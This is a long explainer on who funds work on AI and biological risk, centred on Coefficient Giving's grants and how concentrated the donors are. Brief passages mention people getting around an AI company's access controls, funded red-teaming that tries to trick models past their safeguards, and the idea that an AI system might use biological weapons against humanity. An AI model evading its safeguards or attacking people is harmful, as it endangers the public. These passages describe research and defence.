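# Philanthropic funding of AI and biosecurity work, and its concentration in few donors

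## Who pays for work on AI and biological risk

AI-bio covers research on how artificial intelligence changes the risk of biological weapons and engineered pandemics, and work on defences against them. The field is small and mostly new. Governments and AI companies pay for part of it. Much of the rest depends on a few private donors, especially Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

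### Why AI bears on biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and so far AI mainly affects the knowledge. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain published science and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein data and propose new sequences. Drug developers use them to look for treatments. A chatbot can now also operate a design model for someone who could not run it alone.

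*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. AI may let people with less training attempt what once took an expert, and it may let people who already have the skill do more harm. Legitimate scientists want much the same help, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, points out in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that advice which speeds up work on a vaccine could also help someone misuse a virus.

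The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on where it is measured. On written tests, models now beat specialists. In April 2026, according to SecureBio, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the organization's virology test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. AI also helps novices with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much AI help improves people's performance on a task relevant to misuse. Novices worked on computer-based biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

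*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on standard procedures for eight weeks, half of them with AI models whose safety filters were switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A later pooled analysis of the results suggested that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from some harm to a 2.6-fold gain. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

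Donors may see an emergency in the test scores but a modest effect in the laboratory trial, which used models that are now well out of date. Later models also seem to be more useful to people who already have expertise. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists judged that the model gave experts meaningful help on sensitive tasks but still needed a human's judgement.

Concern has meanwhile spread well beyond specialists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers with ties to hostile states regularly get around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attack. The same article cites a survey of more than 100 national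 security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND was calmer, saying in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that the technology was advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

### Who does the work

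University centres write long policy studies, often with former officials as co-authors. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers topics ranging from safeguards on AI models to disease detection and industrial supply chains. Think tanks do similar work and also bring together officials, companies and scientists. For example, RAND's AI centre and Helena, a private organisation, held a two-day workshop in Washington in January 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on that workshop. In August, RAND published nine measures for preventing a large AI-enabled attack.

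Testing groups such as SecureBio examine AI models, sometimes before release, and report what the models can do. Synthesis screening comes later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. It means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. American screening rules do not bind the whole private market, as the Belfer Center notes, so much depends on companies' willingness to screen. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in Geneva, provides free screening software. Fellowship providers include the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in emerging technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

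Few of these organisations have an obvious customer. RAND can win government contracts and SecureBio can bill a developer for a test, but free screening software and fellowships in congressional offices bring in no revenue, so they depend on donations.

### Who can pay, and how a grant works

Governments have the most money to spend. In October 2026 Britain committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on spotting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, which according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) consists of computing and model credits, access to their models and technical support. This support is useful but cannot cover salaries, and the government says it wants philanthropic money as well.

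Other public bodies work with much less. The United Nations unit that supports the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has four staff and $2.2 million a year, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026) in *Biosecurity Strategy*, a guide from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and the testing of AI models, though the commission cannot authorise this spending.

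Companies also pay as customers and as sponsors. SecureBio asks some developers to cover the cost of an assessment, assesses others for free, and states in its public reports which arrangement applied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, both helped to fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Each funder had one representative on the trial's advisory board, and neither had authority over the design.

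The remaining funders are private givers. A foundation holds money for charitable purposes and usually employs staff to give it away. A wealthy individual may give money directly, set up a foundation, or hire an adviser to find recipients. In each case somebody looks for promising organisations, checks their plans and budgets, and recommends a sum to whoever makes the final decision. The recipient then reports back and usually hopes for a renewal.

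The terms of a grant determine who controls the money once it is awarded. Project money pays for one agreed piece of work. In September 2026, for example, the Hewlett Foundation gave a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to find out whether a model's test scores predict what a person can do with it. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, about 150 students will write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either an AI model or a web search, and a contractor will then try out each protocol without knowing which group wrote it. Organisations value general support because they can spend it as they see fit, whether on rent, salaries or new ideas. But a group that lives on one donor's general support is still not independent, because it has to consider what that donor will want to renew.

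Some donors give money to an institution for a named leader to spend at their discretion. A university centre's director might use such a gift to hire a researcher before any project exists. Donors may also put money into a pooled fund and let its staff choose the recipients. Another option is regranting, in which a funder gives to an organisation that passes the money on to others. Coefficient Giving, for example, has paid for regranting by Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on pandemic defences. Pooling and regranting make donors harder to count, because a small laboratory may list three funders on its website when most of the money came from the same original donor.

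### The couple, the grantmaker and the movement

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. In *Our Story*, they say that most people told them to follow their passions, but that this advice did not get them very far. A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, helped them more. He described how adding iodine to salt prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they began to wonder how many other problems had such cheap solutions. The couple have since donated more than $5 billion and intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. Good Ventures itself has no staff, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna.

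Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, does the staff work. It began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). The renaming on 18 November 2025 was meant to signal that other donors were welcome. Its internal programmes became funds that outsiders can join, and each fund now lists its own featured grants, replacing a single central database.

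The funder has changed its name, but most of its money still comes from Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. Those donors may have provided an even smaller share of the funding for work on AI and biological risk, since The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that they had given mostly to global health causes.

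Coefficient Giving chooses causes by how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much a donor could achieve. In some causes it can compare grants using a measured outcome, such as the level of lead in children's blood. Biosecurity has no such measure, because nobody can observe a small fall in the chance of a catastrophic attack. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained in its renaming announcement that staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking in such cases. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page lists a team of eleven for a fund that has given more than $260 million. A very small group therefore has great influence over a field with few other large funders.

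The three tests reflect effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from two charities coined the name in 2012 as they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of the movement's members give to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare. Others reason that a rare event that could kill very large numbers of people, or end civilisation, deserves priority if few people are working to prevent it. Donors who prioritise preventing such events are called catastrophic-risk donors. The label does not fit every funder. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI only as the technology advanced.

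### Three positions on the arrangement

The funders think they are filling a funding gap. Coefficient Giving argues that too little money goes to safety in AI and biotechnology because companies collect the rewards of moving fast, while the risks are distant and fall largely on other people. Those who share this view also tend to rank engineered threats above natural ones. Scharfman and Strahle's reasons are that AI will let more people attempt an attack and that a designed pathogen could escape the evolutionary trade-offs that limit natural ones.

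Global health security is the established public-health field that prevents, detects and responds to outbreaks of any origin. People who work in it often emphasize laboratories, disease surveillance and trained health workers, which are needed whether an outbreak is natural or man-made. Many of them worry that focusing on the worst imaginable case draws talent and attention away from the outbreaks that happen every year.

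Critics in Washington object that the same small group of donors pays for the research that describes the danger, the advocates who cite it, and some of the fellows who then advise on the rules.

Evidence can at least partly settle the disputes behind these positions. One is whether donors' money changed what researchers studied and concluded, or simply went to people who already held those views. Another is whether an assessor can be independent of an AI developer while relying on it for access and sometimes for fees. There is no agreement on who should pay for screening tools, which protect everyone, including those who contribute nothing. It is also unclear what would replace Coefficient Giving if it left the field, and whether new fortunes from AI companies would bring in more independent donors or only a different small group.

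## How Open Philanthropy became the main funder and turned towards AI

### The gap that Sloan left

In the 2000s the most important private donor in biosecurity was the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York grantmaker that mainly supports science. It opened a biosecurity programme in 2000, a year before the anthrax letters made bioterrorism major news in the United States, and closed it in 2010 after spending $44.1 million. Sloan funded a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which later moved to Johns Hopkins University. It also paid for Interpol to train police forces in preventing bioterrorism.

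Sloan was already interested in DNA synthesis screening. Paula Olsiewski, a programme director there, said the foundation had tried to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail, and that its work helped bring about US government guidance on DNA sales. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years and then moves on, so the closure of its biosecurity programme was routine. It still left a funding gap, because the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also stopped funding the field.

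GiveWell published its first investigation of biosecurity in January 2014, now available as Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. The American government had spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. GiveWell knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011. Given how much the government already spent, GiveWell's staff guessed that a new donor would achieve the most through advocacy.

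They described the inquiry as "rather cursory". It consisted mainly of conversations with four people, including Olsiewski and Tom Inglesby, who ran the Pittsburgh centre that Sloan had supported. Three years later, Inglesby's centre received what was then Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant.

### Why biosecurity came first

In June 2014 Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, ranked the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on. *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) put biosecurity first, research on deliberately cooling the climate second and AI third. His colleagues disagreed about AI. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who saw little danger in powerful autonomous systems, while Holden Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising.

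In early 2015 Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among these risks. Philanthropists spent very little on it compared with governments, so a modest private sum might influence much larger public spending. Some measures would help against both natural and engineered outbreaks. The staff thought no other risk on their list, except possibly AI, was more likely to disrupt civilisation on a massive scale.

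They also saw a difficulty in the overlap with ordinary public health. Projects with visible short-term benefits would be easier to sustain, but the people running them might lose sight of rarer and larger dangers. This was partly why Open Philanthropy wanted a specialist to choose between projects. AI stayed a second-tier priority, in part because Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for research on its risks and nobody yet knew what gaps that would leave.

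While Open Philanthropy looked for someone to hire, it made a grant to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and experts now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. The job advertisement, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, described the broad aim of reducing the threat of major disruption from outbreaks, "whether natural or manmade", and from biological weapons. Jaime Yassif became the programme officer.

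### The first large grants

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the think tank that Sloan had backed in Pittsburgh, was the main early beneficiary. In October 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $2.7 million to fund a fellowship for rising biosecurity professionals. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the center another $16 million over three years.

Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives the reasons for the larger grant. Few people were working on outbreaks that could threaten civilisation, and the field had little independent policy research of any kind. The centre relied largely on government grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought had made it less candid and taken up its leaders' time. The new money was mostly unrestricted. About $1.5 million a year would let staff drop projects they considered less important, and the centre would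 also hire a communications director and do more advocacy.

Open Philanthropy expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. Its own grant averaged $5.3 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the new total. The centre therefore became less dependent on government but much more dependent on one donor. It planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged mattered more to itself than to the centre. The two would discuss which projects to put first.

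The centre received its second big grant in September 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* gives the amount as $20,192,755 over three years, again for policy research, communications and advocacy. The centre received another $10 million in 2023, and two small grants for early-career scholars bring its total to about $49 million.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $6 million over three years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit founded by former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, Open Philanthropy's staff expressed particular confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, who had just arrived from the White House to lead NTI's biosecurity work, and doubted that anyone else would give the programme substantial general support. NTI's plans included work in China and on international norms for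 research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

In November 2018 Open Philanthropy gave NTI another $1.9 million for projects that included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. NTI announced at the time that Yassif, who had investigated the funder's first grant to NTI, was joining to carry out the new projects. Her colleague Claire Zabel investigated the 2018 grant, but the move is still an early example of how small the field was, because the same person chose a grantee and then went to work for it. Open Philanthropy gave NTI a further $8 million in 2020, and later renewals brought the total to more than $25 million.

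In January 2019 Open Philanthropy promised up to $17.5 million over five years to Sherlock Biosciences, a company that grew out of research institutes at Harvard and MIT, and made a separate investment in the company. According to Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences*, the aim was a quick, cheap test that could identify any human virus in a patient's sample. The science team ran the grant, and Open Philanthropy filed it under scientific research rather than biosecurity.

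These grants quickly raised Open Philanthropy's standing as a funder. In 2017, its grants to Johns Hopkins, NTI and a Georgetown University centre came to $25.5 million. *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) records the Georgetown share as $3.5 million. Spread over three years, the total is $8.5 million a year, nearly twice Sloan's yearly average before adjusting for inflation. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* described Moskovitz and Tuna as "top new funders in the biosecurity space". It also reported that a new international coalition had raised around $490 million for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Open Philanthropy was becoming the leading donor for work on the worst imaginable outbreaks, a much smaller field than pandemic preparedness as a whole.

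### How AI entered the programme

The write-ups of the large 2017 grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI don't mention AI. The biosecurity staff were worried about biotechnology becoming cheaper and more widely available. They gave $452,545 for an international meeting on the oversight of risky research. Longterm Wiki's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine* quotes their reason, that wider access "may lower the technical barriers to unleashing a pandemic", and people now make nearly the same argument about chatbots.

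For years AI and biosecurity were separate causes. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, a talk to an effective altruism conference, Zabel described the biosecurity programme and mentioned AI only as another field to compare it with. She said her team worked on biological events that could derail or destroy civilisation, as a way of protecting the long-term future. Some biosecurity experts had warmed to this focus, but others feared it would draw money away from people already suffering, a worry Zabel called very reasonable.

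One early use of AI in the programme was defensive. Longterm Wiki's *Altruistic Technology Labs* records that Open Philanthropy gave $440,525 to a new organisation whose projects included using machine learning to identify who had engineered a piece of DNA. The first grant to treat AI as a danger is harder to identify. Open Philanthropy once paid Cate Hall $25,000 to study "artificial intelligence and biological risks", which were still separate subjects, while she prepared for a career in "one of these fields".

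Open Philanthropy did not immediately change how it described its large biosecurity grants after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When it explained NTI's $7.8 million renewal in 2023, it cited safeguards on gene synthesis, stronger international rules against biological weapons and the need to build the field, but did not mention AI.

The first sizeable grant to combine AI and biosecurity came from the AI side of Open Philanthropy. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, received $2.9 million to create tests of how well language models can do biological research. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse* dates the grant to March 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse*, the money came through a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and the funder classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio*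 lists general support from November 2024 under biosecurity, although SecureBio also tests AI models.

Judging by these grants, the AI staff funded work to find out what models could do, and the biosecurity staff funded organisations mainly concerned with pandemics. This division was loose and has since changed, because the biosecurity team now also asks for tests of AI models. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) says staff may pass an application to another team if it fits better there.

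By 2025 the biosecurity team was treating AI as a possible attacker. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined in 2019 and runs the programme, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that an AI system might gamble on using biological weapons against humanity. He admitted this sounded like science fiction, but thought good defences could make such an attack less appealing. Views among Open Philanthropy's leadership had also changed. Berger wrote in March 2026 that he had at first doubted his colleagues' view of AI's importance, and that people who expected rapid progress had predicted events much better than he had.

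### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie's plan for surviving an engineered pandemic, *The Four Pillars*, makes little use of AI. The usual way to prepare is to list dangerous pathogens and develop a vaccine or drug for each. He thinks this works well against natural pathogens but fails against a determined enemy, who can pick one that is not on the list or alter a familiar one to resist the drug. Soviet scientists, for example, engineered plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. Few lists would have included mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

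He therefore looks for limits that apply to every pathogen. A pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and the easiest way in is through the lungs. It also has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe, which gives people a chance to notice it.

The first pillar is protective equipment, above all the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask. A typical one filters out at least 99% of particles, costs less than $50, works for six months on the same filters and can be stored for more than ten years. If two people wear masks that filter the air they breathe both in and out, and each mask lets through one particle in 100, only one in 10,000 gets from one person to the other.

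Snyder-Beattie wants enough masks to keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running while everyone else stays at home. For the United States, he proposes stockpiling 30 million by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 a mask, so the budget depends on a price far below $50. He reports that some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5.

Biohardening, the second pillar, means turning ordinary buildings into places that keep pathogens out or kill them. Filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours could help. Snyder-Beattie's test is whether randomly chosen people could convert a building within two weeks and cut their exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Finding out would cost perhaps $5–10 million a year. He calls the version that relies on household materials speculative.

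The third pillar is detecting pathogens nobody was looking for, mainly through metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. He wants a warning at least a month before most people would have caught the disease. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month, a roughly thousandfold increase, so the alarm has to come when about one person in 1,000 has been infected. He estimates this would cost under $100 million a year.

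The fourth pillar is vaccines and treatments developed after an attack. Snyder-Beattie says less about it because he considers the other three more neglected and sees them as a way to give researchers time to develop these medicines. He thinks the other three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

How well masks would work depends a good deal on how people would behave. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that decent masks existed during COVID-19 and did not stop it. Snyder-Beattie answered that there had been too few of them, and that a deadlier disease would have made people more careful. He worries more about mirror bacteria, which might persist in soil and dust, where masks on infected people could not contain them. He is also less confident that a hundredfold reduction would protect people working outdoors.

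### The 2026 call for proposals

In spring 2026 the team invited anyone with a relevant project to apply for funding. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it wanted "to spend more and spend faster", in large part because AI could help attackers or carry out attacks itself. The team expected to direct more than $100 million during the year across all its grants, including those from the call.

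Applicants had until 11 May to send an outline of no more than 500 words. Companies, academics and people working alone were all eligible. The call had four categories:

| Category | Purpose | Examples of projects it might fund |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission suppression | Reduce people's exposure to pathogens, especially in the air | Cheap air disinfection; stockpiles of respirators |
| Technical safeguards and governance | Keep terrorists, states and AI agents from acquiring powerful biological weapons | Tests of AI models; stronger synthesis screening |
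| Policy and advocacy | Inform officials and the public, and help governments prepare | Campaigns for screening laws; talks on mirror bacteria |
| Field-building | Bring talented people into the work | Fellowships; help for new organisations; investigative journalism |

AI-bio falls mainly in the second category, where Coefficient Giving has two priorities. One is evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". Existing tests rarely meet that standard, because models score well on written tests but have only a modest effect in the laboratory. The team suggests "rule-in" evaluations, where a positive result would establish that a model is dangerous. One example would test whether models can help experts work on novel dangerous pathogens.

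The other priority is safeguards that still work under attack, even as AI gets better at writing code. Coefficient Giving would like an organisation to check regularly whether a well-resourced group could get past the protections of leading AI companies, for instance by tricking a model into breaking its rules or defeating the checks on who its users are. The team is also interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which developers cannot take back after release. It wants to know how quickly these models are catching up on specific weapons-related abilities.

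This agenda is more practical than that of Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for Proposals*, which asked for help quantifying biological risk. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.4 million through it, largely for estimates of how often biological threats arise, including some from historical records. In 2026 the team especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by "a concrete real-world outcome".

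Coefficient Giving says it is much less likely to fund intelligence-gathering, metagenomic detection, rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light, protection against threats to agriculture, or medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens. Detection and medical countermeasures are two of Snyder-Beattie's four pillars. The team would still pay for advocacy to get governments to fund detection. Its priorities on diagnostics have shifted since 2019, when Open Philanthropy promised Sherlock up to $17.5 million to develop a diagnostic.

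### Why the totals differ

Coefficient Giving reports "140+ grants made" and "$260+ million given" on its biosecurity page. It does not explain how it calculated either figure, and someone adding up published grants can easily reach a different total.

The biosecurity total depends on which grants are counted. The Sherlock and FutureHouse grants total about $20 million, and Open Philanthropy classed neither as biosecurity. If the $260 million leaves them out, including them would raise it by about 8%. Categories can also overlap, as with a $2.2 million grant to the advocacy group Global Shield, which Good Ventures lists among its biosecurity grants but labels as work on risks from advanced AI.

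The same grant can also appear at two different amounts. Good Ventures' *CHS* lists the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant at $19.5 million, whereas Open Philanthropy's page, updated in July 2022, lists it at $20.2 million. When a grant is promised as "up to" a certain sum, the recipient may never receive all of it, and the amount recorded for a multi-year grant depends on whether one counts the award or the yearly payments. Investments such as the one in Sherlock are not grants.

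The date a count stops will soon affect its total more than any of this. The team expected to direct $100 million or more in 2026, which is over a third of the total on the page, so a count that stops at the end of 2025 may fall far short of one made a year later.

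## Where the money goes and how concentrated it is

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its biosecurity team directed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million in 2026 by about September. The team had begun 2026 expecting to direct more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding was $351 million in 2025, with $1 billion or more planned for 2026. Very few people make these decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

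These totals don't show how much goes to AI-bio, because the biosecurity figure includes spending on things like masks and the AI figure mostly covers work on other risks. The table gives a rough picture of individual grants. It leaves out the roughly $49 million for Johns Hopkins and $25 million for NTI, and several of the listed grants paid for much besides biology.

| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Year | Purpose |
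|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET, Georgetown University | $55 million over five years | 2019 | Launch of the think tank |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $42 million ($38.9 million in the grant record) | 2021 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $16.5 million | 2023, later increased | Biosecurity research and training |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $27 million in five gifts | 2023–2025 | Emerging technology, including AI |
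| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $4 million over three years | 2024 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | SecureBio | $3.4 million | 2025 | Early detection of outbreaks |
| Open Philanthropy | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Britain | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching | 2024 | Policy work on extreme risks |
| Open Philanthropy | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $4.6 million over two years | 2025 | American biodefence policy |
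| Open Philanthropy | Individuals | About $3.5 million in three batches | 2021 and other years | Study and early careers |
| Aphorism Foundation | SecureBio | $1.2 million | 2023 | General support |
| Founders Pledge | SecureBio | $890,000 | 2023–2024 | Mostly general support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | About $1 million | 2025 | General support |
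| Hewlett Foundation | CSET | $275,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia | $3.4 million | 2026 | Whether AI test scores predict laboratory ability |

### Think tanks

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies how AI, biotechnology and other new technologies affect security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the $55 million launch grant under risks from advanced AI, so a count of biosecurity grants would miss it. CSET relies on funders outside the university. When it announced the further $42 million, it called Open Philanthropy its "main funder" and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records this grant as $38.92 million over three years and mentions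 an earlier one from January 2021, but neither account explains why the sums differ.

Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research organisation, led CSET at its launch, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. He later became president of RAND, which Open Philanthropy then also funded. Its first gift to RAND was $5.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives his past work, including at CSET, as a reason for the gift. Matheny put the money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET launch grant, recommended another $10.5 million for RAND, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

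RAND's biosecurity money was a separate gift. Press reports in 2023 put it at $10 million, but the grant record lists $16.5 million. Open Philanthropy probably added to the gift and updated the existing entry, since its page showed $14 million in May 2024. It has revised other entries in the same way. It first listed a SecureBio project on early warning of outbreaks at $340,000, but *SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project* later gave $570,000, with a note that the amount had changed in October 2024. So $16.5 million is the better figure for what RAND was awarded, and $10 million was probably right when reporters wrote it. The $10.5 million gift from October 2023 is easy to confuse with the original $10 million, but it went to emerging technology, a graduate school and a centre for China studies.

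Three smaller gifts followed. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, while Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* each record another $2.5 million. With the biosecurity gift, the total is $43.5 million, and there was at least one more award in July 2024. RAND is a large institution with many government contracts, so these gifts do not make it dependent on one donor as a whole, but the units that Matheny chose to fund with them may be much more dependent.

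### SecureBio, students and early careers

SecureBio is the clearest AI-bio organisation in the table, since it tests AI models and runs a detection programme. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists the main grant as $4 million over three years from November 2024. Three months later, SecureBio received $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new pathogens by sequencing samples such as wastewater. According to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*, the money was for more sequencing and research on early warning. With the $570,000 project and an earlier research grant of $1.42 million, Open Philanthropy's awards to SecureBio reached about $9.4 million.

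Hardly any of that money is labeled as AI funding. Open Philanthropy did give SecureBio $18,550 for an online dashboard showing how well leading models do on biology tests. The general support could have paid for far more AI work than this, or for none, but grant records don't show which.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to enter the field, awarding about $2.43 million for early-career work and study on global catastrophic biological risks. The figure is approximate because tuition fees and exchange rates could still change. *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals — Work and Study Support* adds $540,285 from December 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists a further $520,252 for early-career individuals. Together these total about $3.5 million, less than the single general support grant to SecureBio.

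Small awards can still matter a lot in a field this size, because a donor who funds someone's degree or first year of work may also support the organisations where that person later applies for jobs. Coefficient Giving's older grant list includes awards as small as $7,500, for a biosecurity networking event run by Effective Altruism UK. Newer career grants may not appear under biosecurity, because Coefficient Giving used its 2026 call for proposals to direct people who wanted to move into the field but had no project in mind to a separate career funding programme.

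### The other donors

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they make from their companies. It is one of SecureBio's main supporters. The Aphorism Foundation has given SecureBio more than Founders Pledge has, although biosecurity is a small part of its giving. Grantable's *Aphorism Foundation*, drawn from tax filings, puts the foundation's 2024 grants at $43.4 million. In 2023 the foundation gave $10 million to Stanford University and also supported the Obama Foundation.

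Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy people on where to give, but also runs its own funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it directed $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The bulletin also lists $35 million in 89 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, and most of it goes to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Both figures are for AI safety, so they don't show how much either organization spends on biosecurity.

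Sentinel Bio, a specialist funder, was still preparing to launch in 2024 when it became a founding signatory of an agreement to build biosecurity into life science funding (NTI, *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*, 2024). Sentinel Bio says that it pools money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, and that they have no influence over its research or grants. It doesn't name them there or say how much they have given. It also advises donors who give directly. Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* records that an outside donor gave the Johns Hopkins center $1,076,000 in general support on Sentinel's advice.

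Hewlett's money comes from an older fortune made in computers, and the foundation has no particular tie to effective altruism. Its 2026 grant to the University of Virginia, to study whether AI test scores predict laboratory ability, is valuable partly for that reason. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, told the UVA School of Data Science that industry, government and philanthropy base their decisions in this area mostly on models' test scores. His team will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines, and will also try to remove risky knowledge from a model without ruining it for other uses. If the scores predict laboratory ability poorly, part of the case for urgent funding will look weaker, and the finding will have come from a team funded by a different donor.

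Hewlett also gave CSET $275,000 for a year of general support, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre were much larger.

### Separate names, shared money

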